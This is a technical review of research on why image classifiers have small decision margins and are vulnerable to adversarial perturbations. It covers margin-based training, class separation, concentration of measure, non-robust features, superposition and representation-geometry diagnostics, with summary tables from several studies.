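In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared the large-margin loss with DyART, then added DyART's components to the large-margin loss, the simpler method, to see which mattered. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the version of each method that did best against APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four attacks and an improved version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. "Burn-in" is a period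 of ordinary training before the margin loss begins.

| Training method | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
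| With FAB and the smooth boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD-CE, a version of the simple method has the highest accuracy, at 49%. Its accuracy falls to 0.13% under AutoAttack, so practically every test image it classifies correctly is within 8/255 of the boundary. DyART's accuracy is only 0.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and a stronger penalty on small margins (the exponential loss) help, that more accurate distances don't, and that an accurate gradient of the margin helps a great deal. The conclusions about burn-in and the exponential loss rest on tests with APGD-CE, and tests with AutoAttack don't support them, so the improvement was mostly in resistance to APGD-CE.

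Their conclusion about the gradient is more plausible. The simple method can exploit the loophole of larger logits. Larger logits can also mask the gradients that APGD-CE follows, which would explain why APGD-CE fails where AutoAttack succeeds. DyART follows the gradient of the margin at the boundary point, where scaling the logits has no effect. But judging by their labels, the versions with FAB lack both burn-in and the exponential loss, so none of them differs from DyART only in its gradient. Adding the correct gradient to the simple method would test the conclusion more directly.

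DyART doesn't guarantee robustness either. The DyART network that Brooks and colleagues selected for having the highest clean accuracy classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. They didn't include an adversarially trained VGG-16, so their comparison can't show whether DyART's extra complexity is worthwhile.

These results are a reason for caution about newer methods that use the logit gap as the margin. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) does this in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one. It ranks adversarial examples by their estimated margin and concentrates training on those with the smallest margins, pushing them away from the most similar examples of other classes. The margin in its objective compares logits under attack, so a larger value need not mean a greater distance to the boundary. The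 networks in which Ngnawé and colleagues found the logit gap to be a poor guide to distance were two whose training aimed to enlarge input margins.

Larger gaps can also help detect attacks if the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't grow too much. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the gaps this way. Suppose that no logit gap can change by more than L per unit of distance. If an attack with budget ε changes the prediction on a correctly classified image with a gap of q, the wrong prediction has a gap of at most Lε − q. Flagging every input with a gap below Lε therefore catches all such attacks, and it raises fewer false alarms when the gaps of unaltered images are larger relative to L.

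## Why are margins small in the first place?

Researchers don't agree on why ordinary networks place their boundaries so close to the data. The classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart to allow much larger margins. Some theorems show that small margins are unavoidable in high dimensions, but only if each class fills a good part of the input space, and classes of natural images don't. So the cause is probably in what networks learn. The best-supported explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even if a tiny change to the input can reverse that pattern. Overlap between features inside the network may shrink the margins further.

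### How far apart are the classes?

If two images of different classes are 2r apart, a classifier that gets both right can't have a margin above r at both, because its boundary has to pass between them. If classes nearly touched, that alone would explain small margins. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether they do in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For every training and test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of another class. The last column, calculated from the others, is half the smallest distance.

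| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN. On CIFAR-10, a classifier could keep every training image about 27/255 from its boundary, but with ordinary networks almost no images are more than 8/255 away.

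Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors and has margins of at least r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change of size r, it is at most r from its own class and still at least r from any other, so no other class is closer than the right one.

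This classifier requires every possible image of each class, whereas a real one learns from a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts that the classes are far apart but points out that learning from a sample is difficult because an image can still lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own. The ℓ∞ distance is also a weak test of separation, since two images count as far apart if they differ a lot in a single colour value. A larger collection could also contain closer pairs.

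Separation is common in other datasets, but not universal. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the classes of TinyImageNet are typically well separated in several norms, with only four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 images. Of 13 datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), eight had fully separate classes. Separating the classes in the other five required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples.

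Even if robust classifiers exist for images, training doesn't find them. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, because robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images. Too little data may also contribute. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, concludes that learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one, especially in high dimensions.

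### What high dimension makes unavoidable

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies close to any set that takes up at least half of the space, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier labels less than half of the input space "cat", the rest takes up more than half, so nearly every point is close to one that the classifier doesn't label "cat". If cat images were spread over the space, most of them would therefore have small margins.

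Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review several theorems built on this idea. In one, from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues consider inputs in the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. If the density of a class is nowhere above U, and the classifier gives that class less than half of the cube, then at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different prediction. The number of dimensions n doesn't appear. If a class fills a third of the cube evenly, U is 3, and at least 97.9% of its points are misclassified or within 1 of the boundary. Yet two random points of a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart.

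When U is large, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. U is large for a class that occupies only a small volume V, because its density must be at least 1/V somewhere. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. If the classes also lie far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

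Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes are this compact. For each class, they found the smallest box aligned with the principal components that holds all the images, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then exp(−λ), while the cube has sides of 1.

| Images | λ at 32 pixels | Average side | λ at 96 pixels | Average side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
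| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food photographs | 0.82 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| Output of image generators | 1.28 | 0.28 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

A box with sides of 0.45 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about exp(−2,458). Images take up so little space partly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which rules out most of the cube.

With these volumes, the theorem is informative only when π times the mean squared error of the perturbation exceeds λ. For the vegetable seeds at 32 pixels, this requires an error of about 0.25, equivalent to moving every colour value by half its range. Successful attacks in the same study typically needed errors between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't explain these small margins.

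The volumes are rough estimates. A 96-pixel colour image has 27,648 dimensions, far more than the number of photographs in any class, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating and cropping. That is still a small sample for so many dimensions, so it underestimates how much a class varies in its least variable directions, which probably exaggerates the rise of λ with resolution. But the estimate of λ would have to be more than a thousand times too large for the theorem to explain the small margins.

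Large margins may be impossible even where the theorem doesn't apply. Compactness is only necessary for them, and the researchers could not verify the separation that would make it sufficient. They also leave open whether the data or the networks explain why attacks need less mean squared error at higher resolution.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes vulnerability to patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change to the input. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature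 is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose an input with label y = ±1 has first coordinate 0.5y and second coordinate 0.02y. The features x₁/0.5 and x₂/0.02 both equal the label. If an attacker moves one coordinate by 0.03 toward the other class, y·f, the label times the feature, falls from 1 to 0.94 for the first feature and to −0.5 for the second. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an ℓ2 margin of 0.5. One that adds the two features has weights (2, 50) and a score of 2 at the point (0.5, 0.02), so its margin is 2/50.04, or about 0.04. Ordinary training does not penalize the second classifier for its smaller margin, because the loss depends only on how well the outputs fit the labels.

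This account predicts small margins along any fragile pattern that the network uses, which fits the margins measured in different directions. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify unaltered images. The new network did well even when every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class.

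In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to an original training image. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a network with good accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, the network trained on them again had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

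The robustness in that experiment is modest. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained non-robust features, which would explain the difference. The mislabelling experiment is therefore the better evidence.

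It is less clear how general these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are hardly usable in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. This limits the claim that they describe images in general, but not their role in ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with those of robust features, so the two kinds may be hard to separate.

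### Blind spots of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford and colleagues looked for adversarial bugs, their term for adversarial examples that don't use features of the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed, and compared the group's average output before and after the attack. If this average changed about as much as it does between natural images of the two classes, they concluded that the attack had altered real features. If it hardly changed, they counted the example as a bug of the attacked network.

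On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while attacks at larger budgets mostly changed features. So bugs could determine the input margin for many images, even if fragile features dominate at the usual budgets.

The measure is biased in that direction, though, because a smaller perturbation changes every network's output less. A small perturbation could follow a feature that all five networks share but cross only one network's boundary, stopping just short of the others'. It would then look like a bug.

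Crawford and colleagues ran a more convincing test at a fixed budget of 16/255, randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class 95% of the time, but examples designed to fool only one network returned to their original class 86% of the time. So bugs exist, but their share among the smallest perturbations remains uncertain.

### What accuracy leaves out

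In their theory of classification under attack, Zhang and colleagues separate the cost of ordinary mistakes from the cost of being near the boundary. Their "boundary susceptibility" B is the probability that a change of length at most r alters the prediction for a random input. In other words, it is the share of inputs with an input margin of at most r. Let E₀ be the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate without an attack, and let E be its error rate under attack minus the same lowest rate. For two classes and any distribution of data,

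½(E₀ + B) ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B.

For example, if a classifier makes 2 percentage points more errors than necessary and 30% of inputs are within r of its boundary, its excess error under attack is between 16 and 32 points. The excess can be less than 32 points because some inputs near the boundary are already misclassified.

Ordinary training is designed to lower only E₀, which can be almost zero while B is almost one. Zhang and colleagues also show theoretically that the best classifier without an attack can differ from the best one under attack. They study a classifier that estimates label probabilities within small cells of the input space. Without an attack, the best cell width keeps shrinking as the training set grows. Under attack, if the label probability is equally smooth in every direction, the width should not fall below the order of r^(1/(β+1)), where r is the size of the attack and β is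 the smoothness. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this limit is about 0.1, or ten times the size of the attack. A classifier with narrower cells follows more detail and has more boundary near the data.

The cell-width result assumes that inputs fill the whole cube, with a density between two positive constants. Natural images violate this assumption, as they do the one about U. The inequality holds without such an assumption, but it only shows how much harm small margins do, not why they arise.

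### Superposition

Superposition concerns how a network stores features, whereas fragile features are patterns in the input. A layer with 20 units can hold 20 features in perpendicular directions. If it stores more, some directions overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. This does little harm when few features are active at once, as is usual for natural inputs, but an attacker can activate many together.

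Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The reading for one feature is its own value plus the sum of the other features' values, each multiplied by the overlap between that feature's direction and the one being read. The squares of the 99 overlaps add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4. Raising one of the other features by 1 typically shifts the reading by about 0.2. But an attacker who spreads a change of total length 1 over all 99 other features, in proportion to their overlaps, shifts it by √4 = 2.

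Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time, because networks store more features when each is rarer. They then attacked the networks with input changes 10% as long as the average input. The attack caused more reconstruction error in networks that stored more features per dimension, apart from a dip when the features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

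These small networks have no classes, so they have no decision boundary or input margin. Gorton and Lewis studied a real classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. But if a network kept less information about each image, its activations might also be easier to reconstruct.

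Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last stage of the network. PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128, so evidently not all attacks activate many more features there. Because nobody can adjust superposition directly in a real network, they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

### Attacks on classifiers with a bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested classifiers on an artificial task. Each class has its own block of input numbers, and the label is the class whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions before computing the k logits. The table gives robust accuracy for attacks of size 0.2.

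| Dimensions (m) | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts caused a misclassification without also changing the true label. This is good evidence that superposition can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

Their comparison of attack directions is weaker evidence. They derived the change that most increases the logit of class k relative to class j, and PGD's perturbations matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But that change is the gradient of the logit difference, which is the best attack direction against any linear classifier, whether or not it has superposition.

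Attacks transferred between networks whose features were arranged similarly. When correlations in the training data fixed the arrangement, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. Superposition can therefore explain transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to networks learning the same fragile features.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck before the last layer and attacked them with PGD at 2/255. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

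| Bottleneck width | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

The overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the logits of uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89 at a width of 2, but only 0.16 at a width of 10. The overlaps also shrank at the larger width, yet the networks remained about as vulnerable. Superposition in the last layer therefore shapes the attacks on these networks but doesn't seem to be the main reason why the attacks succeed. Earlier layers could still matter, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

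### A rival explanation or a mechanism?

Superposition could be one reason why margins are small, so it is compatible with the margin account. In the linear formula, the margin is the logit gap divided by a slope. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, overlap raises the slope of a reading from 1 to √5, about 2.2, and shrinks its margin by the same factor if the gap stays the same. The theory of logit gaps averages over this slope and doesn't explain its size.

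Superposition and fragile features can also combine. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

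The result is clear, but the choice of data made it almost inevitable. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or about 1, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could erase or invent any weak feature, so the network had little to gain by storing them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network became more robust because it had less overlap or because it had dropped the fragile features. Separating these causes would require changing the overlap while keeping the same features.

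### Measuring the representation instead

If vulnerability comes from how a network arranges its features, measurements inside the network might reveal something that robust accuracy misses. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small fully connected networks on MNIST, 45 of them adversarially with three kinds of one-step attack. They reduced the last hidden layer's representations to three dimensions, then measured how far an attack moved an image's representation relative to the typical distance between images.

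The defences ranked in opposite orders by accuracy loss and by representation stability. Networks trained on the attack labelled ℓ∞ lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack, but their representations moved the furthest on average across all three attacks. Networks trained on FGSM had the most stable representations.

Much of this conflict comes from unequal attacks. The ℓ∞ attack here scales the gradient so that only its largest entry moves a pixel by the full budget, while FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget and still stays within the same ℓ∞ limit. At one budget, the first lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and the second by 23.2. Under FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and geometry agreed:

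| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| On the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, and here the geometry did show that the choice of attack made the results look better than they were. A stronger attack within the same budget would have shown this too. The distance a representation moves is also different from its margin, since a point can move a long way without crossing the boundary, or cross it after a very short move.
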